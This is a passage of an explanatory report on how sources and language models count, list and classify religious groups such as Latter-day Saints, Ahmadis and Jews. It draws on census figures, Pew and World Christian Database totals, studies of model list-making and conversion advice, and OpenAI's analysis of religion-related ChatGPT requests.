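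Sources can also agree on who counts as a member and still give different numbers. Egypt's 2006 census found that about 5% of respondents were Christian, while journalists and government leaders have for years put the figure at 10%. Pew projects its estimate from the census. Hardly anyone denies that Egypt's Copts are Christians, so a model that gives the 5% figure is following one source over another, not excluding half of the Copts on doctrinal grounds.

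### The "widest definition" of a Christian

The main alternative to Pew's Christian total comes from the World Christian Database, edited by Gina Zurlo and Todd Johnson. *Status of Global Christianity, 2025, in the Context of 1900–2050*, a table drawn from the database, puts the number of Christians in 2020 at 2.52 billion, or 32.1% of the world's population. That is about 250 million more than Pew's figure for the same year.

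According to a note to the table, the total uses the "widest definition" of Christians, which covers professing Christians plus secret believers. The note also divides the total into church members, whom the table calls affiliated (2,383 million), and unaffiliated Christians (136 million). A census that relies on self-identification would miss the secret believers. An Indian Christian who writes "Hindu" on the census form could count as a Christian in this total and as a Hindu in Pew's data.

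The definition includes people who keep their faith secret and people who don't belong to a church. It doesn't mention the Trinity or the creeds, so a Latter-day Saint who professes Christianity meets it. The table divides church members only into Catholics, Protestants, Independents and Orthodox, with no separate line for Latter-day Saints or Jehovah's Witnesses. Presumably both groups are among the Independents.

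A model can also overcount by adding up those four lines. They total 2,496 million, which is 113 million more than the table's total for church members, probably because some people appear under two traditions and are counted twice in the sum.

The definition of a Christian does not explain the whole difference of 250 million. The two sources also differ in the other direction on Muslims, with 1.90 billion in the table and about 2.02 billion in Pew's count. The gap is larger for people without a religion, at 0.90 billion in the table and 1.9 billion in Pew's count. Much of this gap probably comes from China, where Pew asks about formal religious identity and the database includes hundreds of millions of followers of folk religion.

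Still, the gap between 29% and 32% is large enough for a reader to guess which source a model used. A figure in between, such as 31%, is more ambiguous. It could be a compromise, or the model could be out of date, since Pew's figure for 2010 was 30.6%.

### When rounding hides the criterion

Two percentages that differ by more than one rounding step (0.1 percentage points for figures given to one decimal place) always look different after rounding. If they differ by less, they look different only when a rounding boundary, such as 96.35 or 96.45, falls between them.

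Pakistan's census recorded 240,458,089 people, 96.352% of them in the Muslim column. Moving the 162,684 Ahmadis into that column gives 231,849,393 Muslims, or 96.420%. The difference is about 0.07 percentage points, and both figures round to 96.4%, so a reader who sees "96.4%" or "about 96%" can't tell whether the model counted Ahmadis as Muslims.

| Muslims in the 2023 census | Ahmadis left out | Ahmadis included |
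|---|---|---|
| Share of Pakistan, two decimals | 96.35% | 96.42% |
| Share of Pakistan, one decimal | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Number in Pakistan, nearest 0.1 million | 231.7 million | 231.8 million |
| Share of Punjab, one decimal | 97.7% | 97.9% |

A slightly different question about the same census can reveal whether a model's figure counts Ahmadis as Muslims. If the model used these data, an answer of 231.7 million Muslims leaves Ahmadis out, and so does a Muslim share of 97.7% for Punjab. Most of the Ahmadis in the census, 140,512 people, live in that province, where including them would raise the Muslim share by 0.11 percentage points.

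The tie at 96.4% is also fragile. If some Ahmadis told the census they were Muslims, a count that includes Ahmadis would stay the same, since these people are already in it, but a count that excludes Ahmadis should be lower. About 5,300 such people would be enough to bring the second figure below 96.35%, so that it rounded to 96.3%. It would take about two million for the two figures to differ as whole percentages.

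Rounding hides many more people in the case of American Jews. According to Pew, they make up 1.7% of the population under the narrower definition and slightly more than 2% under the broader one. A model that rounds to a whole number would give 2% either way, although the definitions differ by 1.8 million people.

JPR's *Israel*, a page by the London-based Institute for Jewish Policy Research, gives four figures for the Jewish population of Israel, which has 10,065,500 residents. The smallest is the "core" population of 7,212,900. It consists mainly of people who identify as Jewish and have no other monotheistic religion, and unlike the state's register, it includes converts "by any procedure". Whether it includes Messianic Jews depends on whether the person counting treats belief in Jesus as another religion. The largest figure is the 7,693,300 people covered by the Law of Return, including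 immediate families.

Dividing each by the number of residents gives 71.7% and 76.4%, which would still differ after ordinary rounding. But a reader can't work backwards from a model's percentage to its criterion, because sources also disagree about who counts as part of Israel's population.

Pew gives the Jewish share of Israel's population as 77% in 2020, while Israel's statistics bureau gave 74% at the end of 2019. Both used the register, so they applied the same religious-law criterion, but the bureau includes the Arab residents of East Jerusalem in Israel's population, and Pew follows the United Nations in leaving them out.

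Foreign workers cause a similar problem. The bureau announced in September 2026 that Israel had 10,305,000 residents, of whom 7,828,000 were "Jews and others". The Times of Israel's *Ahead of Rosh Hashanah, Israel population is at 10,305,000* reports this group as 78.3% of Israelis, which is correct if the total leaves out 304,000 foreign nationals. The group makes up 76.0% of all residents. Ynetnews called the 78.3% a share of "the population", but its population count included the foreigners. IsraelFact's *How Many People Live in Israel?* (2026), which a contractor distributes for the Israel Government Advertising Agency, warns readers about this mistake.

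| Share | Who is in the group | Share of whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.7% | "Core" Jewish population | All residents | JPR |
| 74% | Jews under religious law | Residents, including East Jerusalem Arabs, 2019 | Statistics bureau, in Pew |
| 76.0% | "Jews and others" | All residents, 2026 | Calculated from The Times of Israel |
| 76.4% | People the Law of Return covers | All residents | Calculated from JPR |
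| 77% | Jews under religious law | Residents, without East Jerusalem Arabs, 2020 | Pew |
| 77% | Jews and their non-Jewish relatives | Legal residents, 2025 | DellaPergola |
| 78.3% | "Jews and others" | Israelis, without foreign nationals, 2026 | The Times of Israel |

Two sources arrive at a figure of 77% for Israel by counting different people. In *Israel's population reaches 10 million, but its Jewish demography is changing*, DellaPergola adds half a million non-Jewish family members to 7.2 million Jews. Pew uses a strict religious-law count and a smaller population. The statement "Israel is 77% Jewish" in a model's output could reflect either count, so an auditor would also need to ask for the number of Jews, the total population and the year.

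If a model shortens "Jews and others" to "Jews" and reports that 78.3% of Israelis are Jewish, it counts the "others" as Jews. These include non-Arab Christians, who may not want to be counted as Jews, and people without a religious classification. According to *Israeli Demographics*, the unclassified are mostly people of Jewish descent whose mother is not Jewish, and many came from the former Soviet Union. Under the register's rule, they are not Jews.

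## Which groups does a model include when it lists the branches of a religion?

Readers can learn more from a list than from a percentage, because a list names the groups it covers. Suppose a model responds to a request for the branches of Islam with "Sunni, Shia, Ibadi and Ahmadiyya (which many Muslims do not accept)". This invented answer has four features to look for in real ones: it includes the Ahmadis, puts them last, counts them as Muslims by placing them under the heading "branches of Islam", and qualifies only their name.

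A heading is stronger evidence than a group's position in a list, which is stronger evidence than its absence. The Ahmadis might come last because the model treats their membership as doubtful, because they are few, or because their movement is the youngest of the four.

No published study appears to have repeatedly asked language models to list the branches of a religion and counted which groups they named. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people and models name members of everyday categories, such as trees and fruit.

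### Oranges, tomatoes and Ahmadis

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked American students to rate how good various things were as examples of a category. They considered a robin a much better example of a bird than a penguin, though they knew that penguins are birds. Typicality is how good an example of a category something seems, as distinct from whether it belongs. Later studies found that people asked to list a category's members tend to name the typical ones earlier and more often. Someone who leaves the penguin out of a list of ten birds probably knows it is a bird but ran out of room.

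Language models have a similar tendency. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports that when models respond to a cue, they mostly give words that an above-average number of people also give. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, strengthens this tendency.

When asked for a single example, models give much more uniform answers than people do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, usually eight times per model. For "a tree", 95% of the answers were "oak". In an earlier study, American undergraduates listed as many trees as they could, and 31% put oak first. In 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare models with people, the models' most common answer made up a larger share of responses than the students' did.

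Among the students, 14% named an orange as their first fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers did. Nobody disputes that oranges are fruit, so the models can't have left them out on principle. Tomatoes were the first vegetable for 11% of the students and 0.2% of the model answers, but Parikh points out that a tomato is botanically a fruit, so a model may be right to leave it out. Similarly, when Ahmadis are missing from a list of Muslim groups, the omission may reflect a dispute over whether they count as Muslims. The Ibadis' status is largely undisputed, so an audit needs groups like them for comparison.

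Asking several chatbots doesn't help much, because models that avoided the most common answer mostly chose the same second answer. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments they named other than ketchup. If five chatbots all omit the Ahmadis, a user has learned little more than from the first one.

Asking for something less obvious doesn't necessarily make the answers more varied either. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. A request for "lesser-known Christian denominations" might likewise produce a standard set of examples, and Latter-day Saints could appear often in it even if they were left out of a list of "Christian denominations". Small changes in wording also matter. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" and 88% when Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone".

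### Accepting a group but forgetting to list it

A model can also leave out groups that it would accept if someone asked about them one at a time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested for this kind of omission with rules that leave no room for dispute, such as "contains a double letter". They gave models a rule and a short list of words, and asked them either to judge whether a single word fitted the rule or to write out all the words that did.

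Chen and colleagues scored both versions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of listed items that belong) and recall (the share of items that belong that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten churches qualify and a model lists five of them and nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.67. In the experiment, the smallest of the main group of models scored 0.60 at judging and 0.26 at listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. The main error was leaving out items that qualified. The models interpreted the rules correctly, since they scored about 0.99 when they had to write the rule as a small computer program.

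The difficulty arises because a model writing a list has to choose each item and also when to stop, whereas a model judging one word makes a single decision. If the list ends after "Sunni and Shia", it leaves out the Ahmadis, regardless of how the model would have described them.

So a model could answer "yes" when asked whether Latter-day Saints are Christians and then leave them off a list of Christian churches without having changed its criterion. The mismatch would then be more an oversight than a judgment about who is Christian. The main models in the experiment were fairly small, and they answered without reasoning first. When the stronger GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason, the gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. But Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave more conventional one-word answers with reasoning on than off, so reasoning may improve answers to "list all the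 branches of Islam" but not to "name a few".

Omissions are also hard to notice. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and asked models to review them, the models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. People probably have the same trouble. A reader who has never heard of Ahmadis has no reason to think that a list of Islam's branches is missing anyone, whereas those who object to their inclusion can point to the entry.

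### Ten names out of 50,000

Any short list of Christian denominations has to leave out nearly all of them. A list of ten would include 0.02% of the 50,000 that Zurlo, in *World Christianity*, estimates existed in 2025. The estimate for 1900 is 2,000, and many of the denominations came from splits among Protestants, the rise of Pentecostalism and the founding of indigenous churches.

The total overstates the number of separate churches, because it counts each church once for every country where it operates. The World Christian Database's *Glossary* (2025) gives the example of the Catholic Church, which counts as 236 denominations across the world's 238 countries. No church can account for more than 238 entries, so 50,000 entries require at least 211 separate churches. Most churches are in only a few countries, so the real number must be far higher. Even if there were only 211, a list of ten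 would leave out more than 200.

A group's omission is more significant when the user asks for a ranking, such as the ten largest Christian groups in the United States, because size then determines which groups should appear. The shares below come from Pew Research Center's *2023-24 Religious Landscape Study (RLS-III) Final Topline* (2025).

| Group | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Catholic | 19% |
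| Baptist | 12% |
| Nondenominational Protestant | 7% |
| Pentecostal | 4% |
| Methodist | 3% |
| Lutheran | 3% |
| Presbyterian | 2% |
| Latter-day Saint | 2% |
| Episcopalian | 1% |
| Orthodox Christian | 1% |
| Jehovah's Witness | Less than 1% |

Several other Protestant families also have 1%, so the last two places on a list of ten are debatable, but Latter-day Saints belong in the top eight. If a model included Episcopalians and Orthodox Christians but not Latter-day Saints, size could not be the reason. The model might be applying a doctrinal criterion or naming churches that seem more typically Christian. Repeating the request would show whether the omission was a fluke, but it would not distinguish between those two explanations.

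Jehovah's Witnesses, by contrast, are too small to belong on a list of the ten largest groups. They ranked 25th by membership in a 2008 church yearbook, according to The Christian Post's *Jehovah's Witnesses, Mormons Fastest-Growing 'Churches' in U.S*. Their absence from a top ten therefore doesn't show whether the model excludes them for rejecting the Trinity.

A group's absence from a complete list is stronger evidence of exclusion than its absence from a short one, but only of exclusion from the category in the list's title. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) has an appendix with every denomination that Protestants named in the survey, including "Nondenominational Cowboy Church". The appendix omits Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses but includes the United Pentecostal Church International, which also rejects the Trinity.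 Pew left the first two groups out because it does not class them as Protestants, but it counts them as Christians elsewhere. Someone who mistook the appendix for a list of Christian denominations would wrongly conclude that Pew does not count them as Christians.

### Headings and qualifiers

Compilers who agree that Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses are Christians still put them under very different headings. Pew's survey groups them with the Greek and Russian Orthodox churches, in a category ThePrint describes as "other Christian denominations". Pew's use of self-identification is slightly indirect here, because it counts anyone who ticks "Mormon" as a Christian without asking whether they consider themselves one. "Mormon" is listed beside "Protestant" and "Roman Catholic" on the questionnaire, and Pew asks only people who choose "Something else" or skip the question whether they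 think of themselves as Christian.

The Center for the Study of Global Christianity, which produces the annual table behind the 50,000 figure, also says it relies on self-identification. It calls both groups "North American Independents", which describes where they began rather than what they believe. The glossary of the World Christian Database has a less neutral category, "marginal Christians". One of its two definitions mentions "deviations out of mainline Christianity", and the other, milder one covers bodies that hold most mainstream doctrines except those on the Trinity and the nature of Christ. Wheat & Tares' *Mormons are Marginal Christians* (2013) describes a meeting at which Todd Johnson, one of the database's editors, asked Latter-day Saints how they would prefer to be classified. The blog suggested "other" as less insulting than "marginal".

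Lawson, Xydias and Cragun (2019), in *Alternative Christianities*, group the two with Seventh-day Adventists, whom Pew classes as evangelical Protestants. If a model put Adventists under "alternative" Christianity, its list would match some scholars' grouping and contradict the best-known American survey, but the model might only be repeating a classification from its training data.

For Islam, the World Christian Database's *Religions and Christian traditions* (2026) names Sunnis and Shias as the two primary branches and then lists "significantly smaller" ones, including Ahmadis and Druze. This counts both groups as Muslims, with no qualifier except size, although Pakistani law says Ahmadis are not Muslims and many Druze say the same of themselves. The same page's entry for Jews in the United States names Orthodox, Conservative and Reform Judaism. It omits Messianic Jews, but it also omits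 Reconstructionist Jews, whose place in Judaism is not in doubt, so the omission of Messianic Jews is weak evidence that they were excluded deliberately.

Qualifiers are most informative when they specify who has the doubts. In a chapter on the edges of Christianity, Chryssides and Wilkins introduce both groups among organisations that claim a Christian identity which mainstream believers often question. Readers learn what the groups claim and who disagrees, which they would not learn from "sometimes considered Christian". The Christian Post's headline is even vaguer, because it puts "Churches" in quotation marks without explaining why.

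When a model adds a qualifier to one group, its treatment of other disputed groups also has to be checked. On Wikipedia's *Talk:List of Christian denominations by number of members*, where editors argue about what the list should contain, some posts from 2019 and 2021 reply to a claim that Catholics are not Christians. One editor called Catholics "clearly Christians" and proposed including everyone who considers themselves Christian, naming Mormons and Jehovah's Witnesses as examples. Since some people reject Catholics as well, a model that adds "not accepted by all Christians" only to the Latter-day Saints includes some people's objections and leaves out others'.

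### "Minority religions" in a study of conversion advice

Researchers who test AI systems for religious bias also have to make lists. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to people considering changing religion. The study is part of the work of the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, whose members include academics at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities.

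The researchers chose 14 religious categories and paired each with every other in both directions, which gave 182 pairs. For each pair, a simulated user said they had belonged to the first religion all their life, felt drawn to the second, and wanted the model's thoughts. Twenty models answered, producing 3,640 responses. GPT-5.4 then scored each response from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people scored a sample of 28 responses, and their scores agreed closely with GPT-5.4's.

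All 20 models favoured some religions over others. Every one was more encouraging about joining the Catholic Church than about leaving it, and more encouraging about leaving Jehovah's Witnesses than about joining them. The odds of a model encouraging someone to leave were 58% higher for the Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds of it encouraging them to join were 67% lower. Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, because models may be responding to real differences, such as how much a religion demands of its members.

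The scores measure whether a model encourages people to join a group, not whether it counts the group as part of a religion. A model could regard Jehovah's Witnesses as Christians and still advise against joining because they shun people who leave. The consortium's companion benchmark, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), checks whether answers to everyday ethical questions mention religion, so it doesn't measure membership either.

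The study's own table of religions, however, implicitly leaves Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses out of Christianity. It lists "Catholic", "Evangelical Protestant" and "Mainline Protestant" under "Christian", but puts these two groups under "Minority religions" with the Bahá'í Faith, which is a separate religion. Israelsen and colleagues took their three Christian categories from Pew's survey, which counts both groups as Christian.

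"Minority" may refer only to size. The researchers say they added the three groups to see how models treat "less represented groups", and they do not say that any of these groups is outside Christianity. Five of the six authors work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Latter-day Saints, so they are unlikely to have meant to exclude their university's church. The headings can't have affected the results, because the question given to the models named the two religions but not the categories.

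Size does not fully explain the table, though. Latter-day Saints and Jews each make up 2% of American adults in Pew's survey, and Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists 1% each, yet of these five groups the table puts only Latter-day Saints under "Minority religions". Worldwide size does not explain this either, since *Status of Global Christianity, 2025, in the Context of 1900–2050* puts the number of Jews in 2025 at 15.4 million, fewer than the 17 million members the Latter-day Saint church reports. Latter-day Saints are a small part of Christianity, while Jews are the whole of Judaism, but that difference does not fully explain the table because Shias are a minority within Islam and are listed under "Muslim".

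The researchers also left out Eastern Orthodox Christians and historically Black Protestant churches to avoid giving Christian denominations too much weight in the comparisons. With three Christian groups, 6 of the 182 pairs are moves from one Christian group to another, or 20 if Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses also count as Christian. The same concern about weight would have applied to those two groups, which suggests that the researchers were not thinking of them as Christian denominations when they balanced the list. They probably chose the groups for their size, but size does not explain the heading well.

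Some of the models' replies also touch on membership, although the scores don't record it. When a simulated Protestant felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT-5.4 replied that this "would not just be changing churches" and recommended reading "mainstream Christian critiques". The reply scored 2 for discouragement. A reader could easily conclude from it that Witnesses are not Christians, although it never says whether they are.

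## How do models sort texts, names and conversations by religion?

In classification, a model gives each item one label from a fixed set that someone else has written, whereas it chooses its own headings when it lists the branches of Christianity. The labels might come from a librarian sorting books or a company that wants to know what its users ask about. A program then counts the labels and converts the counts to percentages.

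The person who writes the labels can settle a disputed case, such as whether Latter-day Saints are Christians, before the model reads anything. If "Christianity" and "Latter-day Saint" are separate labels and each book gets only one, a correctly labelled book about Latter-day Saint worship won't count toward the Christian total, even if the model would classify Latter-day Saints as Christians when asked directly.

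### From a message to a percentage

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI economists and their co-authors, describes one system for sorting conversations by topic. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. After software removed personal details, a small model, GPT-5 mini, read the message, along with up to ten earlier ones for context, and assigned it one of 24 labels, such as "translation" or "cooking and recipes". The researchers grouped these labels into seven broad topics and weighted the results to match ChatGPT's total traffic.

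None of the 24 labels is about religion. The instructions to the model give "Is turkey bacon halal?" as an example of cooking and recipes, and "Summarize the Book of Matthew" as an example of writing arguments or summaries. Both choices are reasonable, because most of the labels describe the kind of help a user wants. But a question about Islamic dietary law counts as a question about food because the people who wrote the instructions put it there. An example could also settle a dispute in a scheme that sorts by religion. If the instructions gave a question about the Book of Mormon as an example of "Christianity", the model would probably put similar questions there too.

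The instructions also tell the model to reply with only a single label, which rules out a hedged answer and can make the model look more certain than it is. Suppose that for questions about Latter-day Saints a model gives "Christianity" a probability of 55% and "other" 45% (invented figures). Software that always takes the more probable label would put all of these questions under Christianity, while software that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities would put about 55% of them there, even though the model is equally unsure in both cases.

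People don't find this kind of sorting easy either. Chatterji and colleagues had three people label 149 public chatbot messages by broad topic, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 70% of messages and would agree on 30% by chance (again invented), kappa is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. In the study, pairs of people averaged 0.47, and the model scored 0.56 against the label that most people chose. Pairs averaged 0.66 on the simpler question of whether a message was related to work, but only 0.37 when choosing among 332 work activities. Adding a separate label for every disputed group would show religion in more detail but might make the labelling less consistent.

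### One request under four sets of labels

In an invented sample of 1,000 requests about religion, 600 concern churches that few people would exclude from Christianity, 40 concern Latter-day Saints, and 360 concern other religions or no particular religion. The table shows how the Christian share changes under four schemes, assuming the model correctly labels the 960 requests that don't concern Latter-day Saints.

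| Labels available | Where the 40 requests go | Christian share |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity, Islam, other; one label each | Christianity or other, as the model decides | 60% to 64% |
| Christianity, Latter-day Saint, Islam, other; one label each | Latter-day Saint | 60% |
| Christianity, Islam, other; Latter-day Saint as a subdivision of Christianity | Christianity, with a count of their own | 64% |
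| Christianity, Latter-day Saint, Islam, other; several labels allowed | Latter-day Saint, and Christianity if the model adds it | 60% to 64% |

A model's view of whether Latter-day Saints are Christian affects the Christian share only if the model can choose how to classify them. If the categories list Latter-day Saints separately from Christianity, or as a subdivision of it, the designer has already made that choice, as the researchers had in the 14-category study of conversion advice.

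A subdivision lets readers who disagree with the designer subtract the 40 requests from Christianity to get their own total. Allowing several labels also keeps the information, but the shares may add up to more than 100%, and the model may apply "Christianity" to some questions about Latter-day Saints and omit it from others.

Instructions about when to use "other" also affect how a model sorts texts. Chatterji and colleagues told their model that it should rarely need that label. In a religious scheme with no label for Sikhs, the same instruction could push a question about tying a turban into "Hinduism" as the nearest named religion. Without the instruction, the model might label any unclear case "other", including Latter-day Saints. Even with it, the model in the 2025 study put messages into the broad "other or unknown" group more often than people did.

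### What are 70 million weekly requests about?

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of how people use ChatGPT for religion. According to RELEVANT's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week*, the analysis covers September 2025 to September 2026 and gives shares for five religions. The weekly numbers below are those shares multiplied by 70 million requests, so one percentage point is about 700,000 requests.

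| Religion | Share of requests | Requests a week |
|---|---|---|
| Islam | 45% | 31.5 million |
| Christianity | 34% | 23.8 million |
| Hinduism | 4% | 2.8 million |
| Judaism | 2% | 1.4 million |
| Buddhism | 1% | 0.7 million |
| None of these five | 14% | 9.8 million |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other five shares from 100%. It is twice the combined share of Hinduism, Judaism and Buddhism. If OpenAI rounded each share to the nearest whole percent, the true remainder could be from 11.5% to 16.5%, or roughly 8 to 12 million requests. It could be larger still if OpenAI allowed several labels per request, since a question comparing the Bible with the Quran would then count under both Christianity and Islam.

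Some of the remainder is presumably about Sikhism, the Baha'i Faith and other religions without a published share. Sikhism has no row, although Judaism does and India alone has more Sikhs (over 20 million) than the world has Jews (14.8 million). Other requests, such as a question about whether God exists, may not concern any particular religion. The breakdown by subject is also incomplete. RELEVANT gives 22 million requests about religious texts, 16 million about practices and holidays, and 16 million about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. These total 54 million, leaving about 16 million unexplained.

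Neither RELEVANT nor Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* reports whether Latter-day Saint requests were counted under Christianity or in the remainder, or whether Ahmadi requests were counted under Islam or in the remainder. None of the 24 labels from 2025 is religious, so OpenAI must have used different labels or added a further step to produce shares for Islam and Christianity. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of regularly updated usage figures, describes breakdowns by topic, age and type of first name, but not by religion.

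Tejeda y Moreno, writing for the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* (2026), notes that OpenAI's analysis leaves unclear how the company recognises and counts requests about minority religious practices. Amy Wight, a transport policy analyst in Virginia who has practised witchcraft for 30 years, says in NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) that she sometimes uses AI to find ideas for prayers. If someone like her asked for a prayer to Brigid, a classifier would have to determine whether she meant the Irish goddess or the Catholic saint of the same name. A single message probably wouldn't make that clear, though earlier messages in the conversation might.

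Questions about scripture can be just as hard to classify by religion. NPR also interviewed Rudy Vazquez, a churchgoer in Florida who asked AI to explain Isaiah 5. That chapter is in both the Jewish and Christian Bibles, and the Book of Mormon reproduces nearly all of it. Vazquez attends a nondenominational church, so "Christianity" would describe his request well, but the chapter alone doesn't reveal that. A classifier given only the question would probably label it "Christianity" anyway, because Christians are so much more numerous.

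### How much could one group change the totals?

Latter-day Saints make up about 0.7% of the world's Christians, based on their church's 17 million members and Pew's total of 2.3 billion Christians. If they account for the same proportion of Christian requests, they generate about 176,000 a week. Moving those requests out of the Christian category would lower its unrounded share by about a quarter of a percentage point. The published 34% would have roughly a one-in-four chance of becoming 33%, so rounding would usually hide the decision, as with Pakistan's census.

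The effect would be larger in an analysis limited to the United States, where Latter-day Saints are about two of every 62 Christians, or 3%. If they accounted for the same share of Christian requests, excluding them would lower Christianity's share of American requests by about one percentage point, even if that share were only 34%.

A large company might have a good statistical reason not to publish figures for such small groups. According to Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 70 million religious requests would be about 0.4% of the total. At that share, a random sample of 1.1 million conversations would contain roughly 4,300 religious requests. About 43 of those would concern Buddhism, at 1%, and about 11 would concern Latter-day Saints, at 0.25%. OpenAI may have used a much larger sample in 2026, but a sample of 1.1 million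 would be too small to give a reliable estimate for Latter-day Saints.

A general accuracy test can miss errors about religion because so few messages concern it. A test set of 149 ordinary messages would contain, on average, fewer than one about religion, so a classifier could misclassify every question about Ahmadis and still score well.

Privacy rules can also remove small groups from statistics. When Chatterji and colleagues studied users' occupations, their data partner released no figures for groups of fewer than 100 people. If a sample had included 99 anaesthesiologists, the researchers would have had to omit them or merge them into a wider group such as "medical professionals". That label is uncontroversial, but merging a group of Ahmadis too small to report would mean choosing between "Islam" and "other religions", and so taking a side on whether Ahmadis are Muslims.

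### Which requests count as religious?

Before a system can sort requests by religion, it has to identify which requests are religious. It could classify questions about halal bacon, a Hindu wedding menu or the date of Diwali either way. A system that recognises religion mainly by scripture and doctrine will count a question about the Gospel of Matthew but may miss the one about the wedding menu.

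This could affect some religions more than others. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, criticises the conventional view of religion as a rule book. In Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*, Keane connects that view to scriptural religions, in practice chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. The criticism suggests a possible reason for the 4%, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's analysis undercounted Hinduism, because Keane was discussing how AI companies consult religious leaders about ethics. Simpler possible reasons include Hindus asking ChatGPT fewer religious questions or using other products.

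### Does the analysis conflict with OpenAI's stance on religious truth?

OpenAI wrote in the same analysis that AI "is not - and should not become - an arbiter of religious truth", Christian Today reports. It assigned that role to individuals, religious leaders and congregations. But a table with a row for Christianity needs a rule for what to include, and any rule for Latter-day Saint requests gives a result that somebody rejects.

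Labelling topics by religion doesn't directly conflict with OpenAI's position on religious truth, because a topic label doesn't have to be a ruling on doctrine. OpenAI could file questions about the Book of Mormon under Christianity because Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians, just as Pew does when it counts people. It could also give those questions a separate row and explain that the row is for convenience. Either rule would be compatible with staying out of theology if OpenAI published it. Otherwise, readers might take the row as a statement about who is a Christian. OpenAI's position doesn't help it choose between the rules, though, because individuals, religious leaders and congregations disagree about whether Latter-day Saints are Christians.

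OpenAI's claim that people are using AI "to deepen their understanding of their faith", reported by Christian Today, is harder to support from these figures. A topic label records what a question is about, not what the person asking it believes. A Baptist preparing to debate a Latter-day Saint neighbour may ask a dozen questions about the Book of Mormon, and Christian Today notes that some users may be learning about other faiths. The shares also differ widely from the sizes of the religions. Judaism accounts for 2% of requests, while Jews are 0.2% of the world's population, so either Jews ask far more than other people do or many of the questions come from non-Jews. Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* (2026) has an accurate headline, but its picture shows Muslims praying in Indonesia, and a hurried reader might conclude that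 45% of the people asking are Muslims.

### Guessing a person's religion from a name

Some classifiers label people, often from very little information. OpenAI doesn't ask ChatGPT users their gender, so it estimates the balance from first names, leaving out those that are not typically masculine or feminine. Chatterji and colleagues found that 48% of the active users whose names could be sorted had typically masculine names in June 2025.

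Researchers could use a similar method to estimate religion in South Asia, where many names are associated with a particular community. A researcher with a list of Indian election candidates that omits their religion might ask a model to label each name Hindu, Muslim, Sikh, Christian or unclear. If the model labelled 600 of 1,000 names Hindu, 200 Muslim and 200 unclear (invented numbers), Muslims would be 20% of all candidates but 25% of those with a clear label. The researcher could report either percentage as "the Muslim share".

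Disputed groups are harder to classify by name, because their members often have the same names as everyone around them. Nothing in the name Mirza Masroor Ahmad distinguishes the head of the main Ahmadi branch from a Sunni Muslim. A model with no other information about him would probably label him Muslim, as Ahmadis label themselves, although Pakistan's constitution classifies them as non-Muslim. That label would not reflect a judgment about Ahmadis, because nothing in the input identifies him as one. This would be different for a famous person, because the model could base the label on biographical information from its training data.

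Names are also better evidence of a person's parentage than of the person's beliefs, so sorting by name comes closest to defining membership by descent. An Indian who converts to Christianity but keeps a Hindu name will count as a Hindu, as some converts do on the census for a different reason, and a Messianic Jew called Cohen will count as a Jew. In the United States the method would fail altogether for Latter-day Saints, because a name like David Smith could equally belong to a Latter-day Saint, a Methodist or an atheist.

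### Religion fields in an encyclopedia

Wikipedia biographies often have a summary box that lists facts such as birthplace and occupation, and sometimes religion. Editors have filled in the religion field inconsistently for Ahmadi leaders. Some list "Islam" and add a denomination, while others list "Ahmadiyya Islam". A human reader will probably understand both to mean that the person belonged to a branch of Islam.

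If a program that counts the boxes accepts only entries that exactly match "Islam", it counts the first kind of leader as Muslim and puts the second in a separate category. If it looks for the word "Islam" anywhere in the field, it counts both as Muslim. The programmer probably chose between these rules to deal with spelling and formatting, without thinking about Ahmadis. A model that uses such data to label people could call one Ahmadi leader a Muslim and another a member of a separate religion, even though the editors of both articles described them as Muslims.

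## What do generated images and characters show about who is a typical believer?

A picture usually has to show a person's religion through clothing, objects or a building, whereas the summary box in a biography can state it in words. If a user asks an image generator for "a Christian" and gets a woman wearing a cross, the picture shows that the system associates crosses with Christians. It doesn't imply that people unlike her aren't Christians, because one woman can't represent every church.

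Many such pictures wouldn't settle much either. Latter-day Saints are about 0.7% of the world's Christians, so a generator that drew Christians in proportion to their numbers would produce no Latter-day Saints in a hundred pictures about half the time. If it matched the proportions among American Christians instead, this would happen about 4% of the time. Even if the pictures did include Latter-day Saints, a viewer might not recognise them, because they mostly dress like their neighbours.

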